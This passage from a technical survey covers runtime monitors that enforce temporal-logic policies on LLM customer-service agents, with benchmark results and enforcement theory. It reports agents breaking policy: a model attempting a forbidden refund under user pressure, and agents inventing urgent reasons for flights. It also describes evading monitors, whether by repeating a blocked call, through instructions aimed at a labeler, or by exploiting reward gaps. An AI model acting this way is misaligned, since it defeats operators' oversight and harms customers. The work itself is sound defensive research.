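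Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks whether the trace could still be completed without breaking any rule. This is harder, but it can reveal conflicts, such as the earlier one between an opt-out and a refund confirmation, before the agent breaks either rule. The solver has up to two minutes per check, and Agent-C rejects the call unless the solver finds a way to comply in that time.

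The tests of Agent-C measured whole tasks, using Qwen3-32B on a server with four Nvidia H100 processors. These are the averages for ordinary customer-service tasks:

| Protection | Time per task |
|---|---|
| None | 333 s |
| AgentSpec (rules without a solver) | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s |
| DynaGuard (a second language model) | 494 s |

The 147 seconds that Agent-C added cannot all be solver time. AgentSpec added 76 seconds without a solver, although *AgentBouncer* (2026) found in a different test that AgentSpec's checks take very little time. More likely, agents have to do more work after a rejected call. They may also get further into a task, since the agent completed 53% of the retail tasks with Agent-C and 26% without any protection.

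Rejected calls also use tokens, the pieces of text that providers usually charge for. Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call if it has access to the model's word probabilities. Most commercial providers do not offer this access, so with their models Agent-C must request a whole new call. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, requesting new calls raised the average number of discarded tokens from 18 to 257 per model run.

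ContrAgent's results support the same conclusion. It added a median of 0.135 seconds per SOPBench task, which would be enough time for more than 800 checks, so most of the added time probably came from the agent's reaction to blocked calls. To reduce this delay, a company should give the agent clear instructions after a blocked call before trying to make the monitor faster.

Using a model as the judge is slower still. AgentBouncer, which protects programming agents, uses a language model to judge system calls that its fixed rules do not settle. It averaged 7.8 of these decisions per task, at about six seconds each, which raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. AgentSentinel, a similar system, made 63.7 model calls per task and increased the time by 356%.

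### When the cost matters

Long sessions require a lot of memory or computation mainly when a rule has no time limit or when the monitor rereads the whole trace at every check. A past-time rule with a time window avoids both problems. The retailer can find trouble early by recording the size of each table. If the number of unused approvals keeps growing but the number of open orders does not, an event that should delete those approvals is probably missing.

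When many agents share one history, a fast monitor can still check their calls on one computer. If 1,000 agents each make one call per second, checking each second's calls would take about 2.4 milliseconds of computing time with C-Trace's rules and about 160 milliseconds with ContrAgent's. VIGIL's solver would take 270 seconds, so hundreds of checks would have to run in parallel.

Collecting all the events in one place may be harder than checking them. Ferrando assumes a central layer that gives each monitor its events in a fixed order, and leaves other systems to reconstruct distributed traces.

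Some rules also take longer to check as the number of agents grows. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) tested a rule about communication between agents that can exchange messages only at short range. Checking it took an average of 17 milliseconds per time step with 30 agents and 142 milliseconds with 50. Checking the rule separately from every agent's position would multiply that time roughly by the number of agents.

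A limit that applies to the whole company can make refunds queue. Suppose all agents together may refund at most $50,000 a day. The payment system has to check the total and pay in one uninterrupted step. If that step takes 20 milliseconds, the company can pay at most 50 refunds per second, however many computers it has. It could instead give each of ten payment servers its own daily limit of $5,000. The servers could then work in parallel, but one might have to refuse a refund while the others still had money left.

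Fetching data from remote storage can take longer than the check itself. If a rule needs five facts from a database and each look-up takes 2 milliseconds, fetching them one after another takes 10 milliseconds, about 4,000 times as long as C-Trace's average check. Fetching all five in one request would avoid most of the delay.

Keeping the facts in the monitor's own memory is faster still, but a crash would erase them. After a restart, a monitor with an empty table would act as if no customer had received a refund in the last 30 days. Basin and colleagues' system for live events therefore saves the monitor's state at intervals, so a replacement can start from the last saved copy. The replacement must then read the events logged since that copy before it allows another refund.

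## Written rules that resist formal statement

The courtesy rule takes one line of temporal logic: G(email → courteous), meaning that every email the agent sends is courteous. It is a safety rule, since one rude email violates it for good. What the retailer lacks is a program that can decide "courteous" as reliably as it decides "this refund exceeds $100". Rules resist formal statement for six main reasons:

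| Cause | Workplace example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Promise nothing unreasonable | An agreed test for "unreasonable" |
| Meaning of free text | Never admit fault in an email | A reliable way to recognize an admission |
| Purpose | Open a customer's record only to handle a return | The reason for the look-up |
| Unrecorded facts | Refund only after the goods arrive | An event for the arrival |
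| Duties after a breach | Report an unapproved refund within an hour | A formula that keeps the breach on record |
| Comparison between sessions | Treat like customers alike | The other customers' sessions |

### Judgment, meaning, purpose and missing facts

Two experienced managers can read the same email and disagree about whether it was unreasonable to promise delivery by Friday. A better program would not settle the disagreement, because the managers have not agreed on what it should compute. Laws also contain conditions that require human judgment. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if the hospital suspects a crime. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, point out that without the requirement of suspicion, the clause would let hospitals give the police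 the health information of anyone who has died. Their formula therefore includes a predicate for the suspicion, and a person has to supply its value.

People may agree on what a piece of free text means while a program gets it wrong. Most readers would take "we should never have shipped that kettle" as an admission of fault. A search for "our fault" misses that sentence but wrongly flags "the courier says it was not our fault".

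Purpose leaves even less evidence. An agent that opens a celebrity's order without a work reason makes the same call, with the same arguments, as one that is handling the celebrity's return. A purpose rule can also be unclear. HIPAA permits a hospital to send patient data to a health authority to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues could not tell whether the authority may then use the data for some other lawful purpose. A strict reading protects patients better, but it could stop a laboratory from billing for a blood test because the doctor forgot to list billing as a purpose.

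Missing facts are the easiest of these problems to solve. If the warehouse records returned goods only on paper, no monitor can check that they arrived before the refund, but a scanner at the warehouse door would record their arrival as an event the monitor can use. Xiao and colleagues' rule library for τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with written policies, contains the 37 policy rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. It omits the rules that need facts from the database.

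### Duties that follow a breach

Suppose the retailer adds a rule that if the agent pays a large refund without approval, it must report the payment to a manager within an hour. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has broken another rule. A hurried translator might combine it with the approval rule:

G(large → (approved ∨ F[≤1h] report))

This formula makes reporting an alternative to approval. An agent that never asks for approval, and reports every payment afterwards, complies perfectly.

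Guido Governatori's *Thou Shalt Is Not You Will* (2015) uses an example from privacy law to show how such a mistake can spread to other rules. To apply the argument to the refund agent, suppose the retailer also says that the agent may add a $20 voucher only to a large refund it was permitted to pay. The agent pays $180 without approval, reports the payment, and adds a voucher. A manager would say that the report made up for the first breach and that the voucher was a second breach. But the trace satisfies the combined formula. If the translator treats an action as permitted whenever the trace satisfies the formula, both the refund and the voucher count as permitted. Governatori took such cases as a reason to doubt that temporal logic suits real norms, and he favors logics in which obligations and permissions are basic notions.

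The wrong verdict disappears if the translator writes the duty and its repair separately, and ties the voucher to the approval itself:

- G(large → approved)
- G((large ∧ ¬approved) → F[≤1h] report)
- G(voucher → O(large ∧ approved))

The example session now violates the first and third formulas and satisfies the second. The retailer can also tell a breach the agent reported from one it concealed, which the combined formula did not allow.

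DeYoung and colleagues had already separated actions from permissions in this way. They use one predicate for sending a message and another for being allowed to send it, and require G(send → maysend). The second predicate has its own definition, taken from the law, under which a message is allowed if at least one permission covers it and it meets every restriction.

Governatori's argument therefore succeeds against the combined formula but does not show that temporal logic must give the wrong verdict. It does identify a real difficulty, since the translator has to work out by hand which duty repairs which breach and which permissions depend on others. This is easy with one voucher rule, but a long contract may have penalties for late payment, further penalties for not paying those, and discounts that depend on never having been late.

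### Treating like customers alike

Ann and Ben each return an identical unused kettle 31 days after buying it, one day past the deadline. The agent refunds Ann and refuses Ben. Consider a monitor that reads one session at a time:

- It must accept Ann's session, because a retailer that refunds everyone on day 31 treats them alike.
- It must accept Ben's session, because a retailer that refuses everyone on day 31 also treats them alike.

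The monitor therefore accepts both sessions, although together they break the rule. This happens whatever logic the monitor uses and however much each trace records, so a better formula for single sessions cannot fix it.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if each of its traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it can accept or reject a system's traces as a group. Their examples come mostly from computer security. Showing that a secret does not influence what outsiders observe requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret. A limit on a service's average response time is another example, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

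Equal treatment compares sessions in pairs. If π and ρ stand for sessions, the rule is:

∀π ∀ρ (like(π, ρ) → same_decision(π, ρ))

One unequal pair proves a violation. No number of equal pairs proves that the agent will treat the next customer the same way.

The retailer can check past decisions with an ordinary monitor by putting them all in one trace. Let decide(c, k, d) record that customer c, in circumstances k, received decision d. The violations are the values that satisfy:

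∃b ∃e (decide(c, k, d) ∧ O decide(b, k, e) ∧ d ≠ e)

Here b is an earlier customer in the same circumstances who received a different decision, e. The monitor needs only a table of the decisions made for each k.

The formula shows that someone has to choose what k contains, but it doesn't settle the choice. If k lists only the product and the number of days, a customer with a broken kettle looks the same as one who changed their mind, and the monitor raises false alarms. If k includes the exact price, the time of day and the full text of the complaint, no two customers match, and the monitor never reports anything. The retailer must also decide whether ten years of loyal custom is a legitimate reason for leniency.

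Some questions about fairness also concern rates. If the agent refunds 80% of late returns in one city and 60% in another, comparing any two customers' records may not reveal unequal treatment. With ten customers per city, eight refunds in one and six in the other could easily arise by chance. The retailer would need many more cases and a statistical test instead of a temporal formula.

### What formal privacy law leaves to people

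The best evidence of how much of a long written policy a program can check comes from work on privacy laws. DeYoung and colleagues formalized the clauses that govern sending personal information in two US laws, 84 in HIPAA and 15 in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial institutions. They left out sections with abstract requirements, such as a duty to develop standards that ensure the security of customer records.

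Writing the formulas did not remove the need for judgment. All but one of the 99 clauses depend on what information a message contains, and DeYoung and colleagues leave that to people because messages may be free text. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses and half the GLBA clauses also involve someone's purpose or belief. The following estimates of the remaining work come from their figures:

| Human effort for each disclosure | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
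|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| Substantial, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

Even the first row requires some preparation. A bank's lawyers can approve the text of the annual privacy notice once, and then a program only has to check that each customer received that text. A hospital can give its information desk access to only the patient directory, so that every disclosure from the desk serves the directory's purpose.

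An auditor needs to combine automatic log checks with human judgment. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that evaluates every condition that can be checked from the log and returns a shorter policy containing the conditions that remain undecided. One example requires an organization to answer a person's request for their own records as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. If the log shows an answer on day 12, the algorithm marks the 30-day limit as met. A person must still decide whether an earlier answer was feasible and whether the message contained the records. Garg and colleagues proved that any extension of the log satisfies the shorter policy exactly when it satisfies the original. They estimate that the algorithm can evaluate every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions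 in another 24.

*Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) describes a later monitor from the same line of work, which avoids open questions by requiring complete information about every event it reads. For example, one GLBA rule lets a bank give a customer's data to an unaffiliated company if it has notified the customer or does so within 30 days. Before the monitor can check the timing, someone must determine which messages count as notices. The monitor checked selected HIPAA clauses 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a method much like that of Garg and colleagues. However, the test traces came from a random generator that supplied all of this information, so the speeds do not include the time people would need to determine it.

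In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois identified which parts of the regulation a program can monitor and wrote those parts in MFOTL. They then ran MonPoly on real logs from industry and found violations. In audits of this kind, people judge whether a privacy notice is adequate, and the monitor checks that the company sends it when it should.

All these results depend on how someone interpreted the law. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) observes that earlier formalizations covered small portions of privacy law and often used ad-hoc interpretations made for a particular application. A monitor that reports no violations therefore shows compliance with only one interpretation, which a regulator may not share.

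Formalizing a law can also reveal mistakes in it. One GLBA clause restricts what an outside company may do with data it receives from a bank. Suppose the bank sends data to company A, A lawfully passes them to B, and B wants to sell them to C. The clause does not apply to B, because B did not receive the data from a bank. DeYoung and colleagues call this a loophole and offer a formula that traces the data back to the bank. If a company monitors its own data, its lawyers have to decide whether to follow the law's wording or its apparent intention.

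### Two very different results on R-Judge

How much a monitor misses also depends on who writes the rules, and from what. R-Judge's labeled agent records offer a rare comparison, because two groups applied deterministic temporal rules to all 571 of them. Kekatos and colleagues used their five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent. The counts for ContrAgent below follow from its average recall and precision:

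| | Unsafe records caught | Safe records reported | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) | 62% |
| ContrAgent | about 262 of 301 (87.0%) | about 8 of 270 (3%) | 97% |

Since 53% of the records are unsafe, a report from the general rules is little more informative than a coin toss. Because most of the harm lies in the meaning of the text, Kekatos and colleagues conclude that R-Judge marks the limit of what monitors of event structure can detect. ContrAgent's result shows that such monitors can detect much more than the five rules Kekatos and colleagues used.

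ContrAgent's rules had a better starting point because Xiao and colleagues derived them from R-Judge's own list of risks, which covers the kinds of danger in the records. Kekatos and colleagues wrote theirs without reference to any benchmark's tools. ContrAgent can also search messages and tool results for text patterns, while the five general rules depend on tool names. One of ContrAgent's most useful rules requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before sending anything.

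In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent, and none of the five general rules reports it. Kekatos and colleagues then wrote a specific rule that permanent access requires earlier consent. With that rule, MonPoly reported the violation, and it no longer did so when they added a consent to the trace. The new rule used the same logic as the general ones, but someone had to think of permanent access before writing it.

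The 87.0% is therefore a poor forecast for a company whose dangers nobody has listed. A test on AgentDojo suggests how much advance knowledge can help. Without any rules, 18.0% of the attacks succeeded. When the runs were replayed, 5.3% succeeded under rules written without knowledge of the attacks, and 1.7% under rules learned from them. Xiao and colleagues treat the last figure only as a diagnostic, because they tested those rules on the same attacks. R-Judge's risk list provides less advance knowledge than the attacks did, since it describes types of danger rather than individual records.

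ContrAgent scored 91.8% on F1, which combines recall and precision, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model as judge, scored higher still. Xiao and colleagues say that classifying the records ContrAgent missed depends on their meaning, so the two groups agree about the remaining cases.

### Mistakes in translation

Even a rule with clear predicates can be mistranslated into logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers and learners made more errors translating English into LTL than reading formulas. Some people left out the "always" at the front. For the identification rule, that gives open → O find, which applies only to the first event of the trace. In a session with the events email, open, the first event is not an open, so the formula is true and the monitor misses the violation.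 Others forgot that "until" requires its second part to happen, which makes ¬open U find too strict for a session about opening hours.

Language models now do much of the translation from written rules to formulas. In ContrAgent, a model first writes a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program then replaces them with predicates from a fixed list, so the model can't introduce a predicate that the monitor is unable to evaluate. Another step turns the finished formula back into English so that a person can compare it with the original rule. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect the libraries before the experiments and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

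*MENTOR* relies more on testing. One model translates the company's manual into rules. A second generates example sessions and labels each one as compliant or not. A program then runs the rules on the examples and returns any disagreements. The translating model can correct its rules or contest a label by citing the manual, and a third model resolves any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

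MENTOR's developers say that agreement is evidence of a good translation, not proof. All three models work from the same manual, so they can make the same mistake. If they all interpret "large refund" as the price of the goods without shipping, the rules and the examples will agree but both will be wrong. The method also needs a capable model. The main experiments used Claude Opus 5 for translation, and agents followed the manuals less well when weaker models translated them.

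A translation may also refer to the wrong event or field. Suppose a model writes the total rule to add up the prices returned when the agent opens orders, instead of the amounts the agent refunds. If the agent opens a $300 order twice to answer a customer's questions, the monitor counts $600 in refunds and blocks the customer's next refund. Or suppose the two-person rule compares the requester's employee number with the approver's email address. These always differ, so the monitor never reports a violation, even when Ann approves her own request.

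Both formulas are grammatical and use fields that exist. Amazon's AgentCore can draft policies from plain English, and automated checks can find a draft rule that permits everything or can never apply. They are less likely to find a rule that adds up the wrong column. Two short test sessions would expose both mistakes, one with two look-ups and no refund and the other with the same person requesting and approving.

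Errors in reading the events are a separate problem, and they may be small for tool calls. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs and corrected the predicate that mattered most, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded. Detection rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. Predicates about the meaning of text would probably gain more from correction, as the personal-data labels did in C-Trace.

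### Workarounds and what they lose

The easiest workaround is to replace the written rule with one that can be measured. For "promise nothing unreasonable", the retailer can forbid delivery dates earlier than the carrier's estimate and compensation above $20. For courtesy, it can require a greeting and ban a list of insults. The monitor then gives consistent verdicts, but it checks a different rule from the written one. An email can greet the customer, avoid every insult on the list and still be contemptuous. Fixed wording, like the bank's annual notice, is safer because a person has read it, though it cannot answer an unusual question.

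Substitutes can also distort the overall results, because programs detect some violations more easily than others. On τ²-bench, all three policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, did so in 97 to 99% of the runs it otherwise completed successfully. Its rate of completing a task correctly and without a violation in all four attempts was therefore zero in all three domains. When Xiao and colleagues excluded that one rule, the rate rose to 19–59%, depending on the domain. A manager who saw only the zero might conclude that the agent was useless, without knowing how much a rule about formatting turns had lowered the score.

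A second workaround is to let a person or a model make the judgment and record it as an event. If judged(e) means that a reviewer has found email e courteous, the rule becomes G(send(e) → O judged(e)). The monitor can guarantee that every email sent was first judged courteous, but not that the judgment was right. The record should identify the exact text, since otherwise the agent could get approval for one draft and send another.

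Human review delays every email. MENTOR uses a language model, called a labeler, for similar decisions. One of its manuals allows business-class flights only if the traveler has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason. The labeler reads the user's request before the agent makes its first call and records whether the user gave such a reason, so the agent can no longer supply one itself. For free-text tool results, the labeler picks one label from a short list or none.

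The most expensive labeler cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per test case. Open models did poorly, but Qwen3-4B, a small one, did well after training on GPT-4.1's labels from a single domain. A labeler can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor should replay the recorded answer and keep the model's version with it. Text from outside the company may also contain instructions aimed at the labeler.

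Some judgments can wait until after the action. DeYoung and colleagues recommend that hospitals give staff access to records first and review the doubtful cases later, because a doctor in an emergency cannot wait for someone to confirm the purpose. This protects patients' health but gives somewhat less protection to their privacy, since a reviewer can discipline a curious employee only after the employee has read the record. A retailer can require the judgment before issuing a refund, because an hour's delay does little harm.

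Later review usually covers only a sample. If 1% of the agent's emails are discourteous, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Random sampling is therefore better for estimating how often something goes wrong than for catching a particular rare case. *Regret Minimizing Audits* describes a method that divides actions into types, such as access to celebrities' records and access to everyone else's, and learns from each round of audits how many of each type a person should inspect.

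A monitor can help choose which sessions to review even when it cannot judge whether they followed the rule. For a rule requiring equal treatment, it can select pairs of customers who had the same product and a similar delay but received different decisions, and pass both sessions to a reviewer. The reviewer may find that the decisions differed because Ben's kettle was missing its lid. If many pairs have explanations like this, the retailer can add the condition of the goods to the log so that the monitor stops selecting them.

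## Blocking or reporting, and testing the monitor

A monitor that selects sessions for human review does not change what the agent does. The retailer may also want enforcement, in which the monitor acts on its verdict by blocking, changing or adding an action. Mistakes then matter more, because they can stop legitimate work instead of just wasting a reviewer's time. Some rules that a monitor can easily check also cannot be enforced.

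### What halting can enforce

Fred Schneider began the theory of enforcement in 2000 with monitors that can only end the run when the next action would break the rule. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts that these monitors can enforce only safety rules. This limit follows from two requirements on enforcing monitors that *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* describes. Soundness means that whatever the monitor lets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor doesn't interfere with runs that already obey it.

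Suppose a halting monitor enforces a rule, and consider any trace that violates that rule. Soundness requires the monitor to stop this trace at some event. The decision to stop depends only on the prefix up to that event, so the monitor would also stop every other trace that begins the same way. Transparency forbids stopping a trace that obeys the rule, so every trace with this prefix must violate the rule, which makes the prefix bad. Every violating trace therefore has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety rule by definition.

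Halting an agent over one violation can also stop legitimate work. If the monitor ends a session because of one unapproved refund, a customer whose refund went through a minute earlier may never get an email. Most agent monitors refuse the single call and let the agent continue. In ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, each rule specifies whether to block the call, replace it with a safer one, or refer it to a person.

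### Holding back and adding actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that edit the sequence of actions. A suppression automaton can drop actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety rules. One is the notice rule without its deadline, G(refund → F email), even though no monitor can reach a verdict on it while the agent is working. The monitor would proceed as follows:

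1. When the agent proposes a refund, hold the call and tell the agent that the refund is queued.
2. When the agent proposes the confirmation email, pay the refund.
3. If the payment succeeds, send the email. If it fails, discard the email and tell the agent.

If the agent never writes the email, the refund is never sent, so there is nothing to confirm. Holding the payment fails if the agent needs its reference number to write the email, because the agent and the monitor would then wait for each other. Holding calls also takes memory. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* reports that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the rules that finite automata can check.

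### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

The early theory assumed that a monitor can stop any action. David Basin and others dropped this assumption in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), which separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. So blocking enforces a safety rule only if the monitor can always prevent the event that completes a violation.

The 24-hour deadline makes the notice rule a safety rule, but a monitor can't enforce it by blocking an action, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes without a confirmation. The monitor has to act itself. It could send a standard confirmation after 23 hours if the agent has not written one. This requires a timer, access to the email system and approved wording, and it still fails if the email system is down.

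The agent's gateway may be able to enforce only one of the two readings of the two-person rule. If the rule forbids people from approving their own requests, and managers give approvals in a separate application, the gateway can detect that Ann approved her own request but can't prevent it. If the rule requires somebody else's approval for a payment, the gateway can block a payment that lacks it.

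| Rule | What the monitor can do | Does this enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Block the call that opens the order | yes |
| Approval | Block the refund | yes |
| Notice | Send the email itself | yes, if the email system works |
| Payment method | Block the refund | yes |
| Total | Block the refund | yes, if the check and the payment are one step |
| Two persons | Block the payment | only on the second reading |
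| Courtesy | Hold the email for a reviewer | only as well as the reviewer judges |
| Equal treatment | Hold a decision that differs from an earlier one | no, a person has to choose |

Equal treatment requires two decisions made in the same circumstances to match, but it doesn't specify which one was right. If the monitor forced each decision to match the first, one mistaken refund would require the retailer to repeat it for every later customer in those circumstances.

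A monitor can also remind the agent of unfinished duties. When the agent tries to end a session, ContrAgent lists any that remain and prompts the agent to complete them. The agent violates the rule only if it still stops without doing so.

### Rejecting a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each call before the agent finishes proposing it. Once the model has written the tool's name and arguments, Agent-C looks up any outside facts the rules need, adds the call to the trace, and uses the Z3 solver to determine whether some continuation could still satisfy every rule. If not, the model has to write another call. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

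The main test used the 165 customer-service tasks in τ-bench and 34 new ones in which the user tries to obtain something the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to PayPal and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund, although the policy in its prompt prohibited it. In the table, conformance is the percentage of runs in which the agent broke no rule:

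| | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 91.9 | 100 |
| Conformance, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 71.3 | 100 |
| Conformance, hostile retail users | 23.5 | 100 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Conformance, hostile airline users | 47.1 | 100 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Tasks completed, retail | 76.5 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Tasks completed, airline | 42.0 | 43.5 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

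Over all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. According to the paper's summary, the share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. An average of the two ordinary domains, weighted by number of tasks, gives lower completion rates, but each model still gains about three points, from 66% to 69% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61% to 64% for GPT-5.

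The test measured conformance against the same rules that Agent-C enforced, and the developers had already proved that Agent-C never returns a call that makes those rules impossible to satisfy. The 100% score therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but not that the rules match the written policy.

For example, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The formula checks whether the refund method matches the original or has "gift_card" in its name, so it would accept somebody else's gift card. The run would then count as conforming unless the payment tool rejected that card.

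The other measures also depend on conformance. A run counted as harmful only if the agent broke a rule, so Agent-C's rate of zero harmful runs follows from its 100% conformance. A task counted as completed only if the agent broke no rule, so some of the gain in completed tasks may come from tasks that the unprotected agent also finished, but by breaking a rule. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed 35.8% of the airline tasks and AgentSpec 38.7%, although AgentSpec let the agent break a rule in about a fifth of the runs.

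### Warning the agent or ending the run

AgentLTL, the system by Elkoussy and Perez, gives each run a compliance score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Every rule has a weight, and the score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. Suppose the retailer gives approval a weight of 4, payment method 3, identification 2 and notice 1. A session with a missing email then scores 0.9, and one with an unapproved refund scores 0.6. Elkoussy and Perez chose a weight of 4 for the overall order of calls and only 1 for exact arguments, so that one early arithmetic error does not lower the score too much.

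They tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as tool_a, so a model could reach the right answer only by following the procedure. In the first setting, the monitor only scored the finished run. In the second, it blocked a violating call with a warning but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, it blocked violating calls and ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Each cell gives the average compliance score and the share of correct answers, both in percent:

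| Model | Score only | Block with a warning | End the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 / 32.5 | 71.7 / 30.0 | 62.3 / 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 / 50.8 | 96.1 / 91.1 | 87.7 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 / 43.3 | 82.9 / 40.3 | 79.9 / 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 / 55.6 | 86.7 / 78.6 | 53.0 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 / 98.9 | 89.6 / 84.2 | 93.7 / 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 / 94.4 | 82.3 / 71.1 | 73.9 / 64.4 |
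| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 / 82.8 | 89.1 / 76.7 | 72.4 / 59.7 |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models, but it also lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share of correct answers rose by about two points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez write that ending the run was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their figures it was worst for three on compliance and for five on correct answers.

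They have no general explanation of when enforcement helps. One likely reason for the losses is that each task's rules come from a single reference run, so a model that reaches the right answer in a different order breaks them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly without intervention, though it often departed from the prescribed order, and its score fell 23 points when the monitor enforced that order. A retailer should therefore check that an ordering rule matters before enforcing it.

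The second setting is unsuitable for payments because an agent could issue an unapproved refund by repeating the blocked call. Models repeated only about 2% of blocked calls, but an attacker could instruct the agent to do so. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending the run partway through a transaction can leave systems in an inconsistent state, as when the agent has cancelled an order but not yet refunded it.

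### Using the score in training

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and the correctness of the answer and similarity to the reference run made up a quarter each. On the full set of tasks, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 56.2% to 77.5%, while the average number of tool calls dropped from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%.

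The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the compliance score, because the model was also rewarded for correct answers and for copying the reference. Training on a monitor's score also makes that monitor a weaker test, because the model may learn to exploit a gap in a formula, and the score will not reveal this. The retailer could keep some rules out of training and use them only for testing.

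### Correct results from broken procedures

Many benchmarks score only the final result. τ²-bench checks whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that refunds the right amount without identifying the customer can still get full marks. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check 4,464 recorded runs against the written policies as well. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks with the right result in all four attempts. The second is the percentage that also had no violation in any attempt:

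| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0 | 36.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7, without the strictest rule | 59.6 / 59 | 36.0 / 26 | 25.4 / 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 12.3 |

The strictest rule bans writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. It accounts for nearly all of Claude 3.7's failures in retail, but without it the model still loses 10 points in the airline tasks and 6 in telecom. The other models' figures include this rule, so they are not directly comparable with Claude's second row.

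Some of the remaining violations are more serious than a formatting mistake. In telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the runs that reached the right result. A company should therefore count violations separately for each rule.

### Testing a formula

The simplest test of a rule is a set of short traces with known verdicts. For the single-use approval rule, G(large → Y(¬large S approve)), the retailer might use five:

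1. approve, refund $180 (complies)
2. refund $180 (violates)
3. approve, refund $180, refund $150 (violates)
4. refund $100 (complies, because the rule starts above $100)
5. approve, refund $60, refund $180 (complies, because the small refund doesn't use up the approval)

To find out whether these traces are good enough, the tester can put mistakes into the formula on purpose and check that at least one verdict changes. Programmers call this mutation testing.

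| Altered formula | Mistake | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| G(large → (¬large S approve)) | "previously" is missing | 1 |
| G(large → O approve) | one approval serves forever | 3 |
| large → Y(¬large S approve) | "always" is missing | 3 |
| the original, with "large" meaning at least $100 | wrong limit | 4 |
| G(large → Y(¬refund S approve)) | small refunds use up approvals | 5 |

Traces 1 and 2 are the obvious ones to write, but together they expose only the first of these five mistakes. A few alterations don't change the formula's meaning, so no trace can expose them. For example, G(open → O find) and G(open → Y O find) always agree if no event is both an open and a find.

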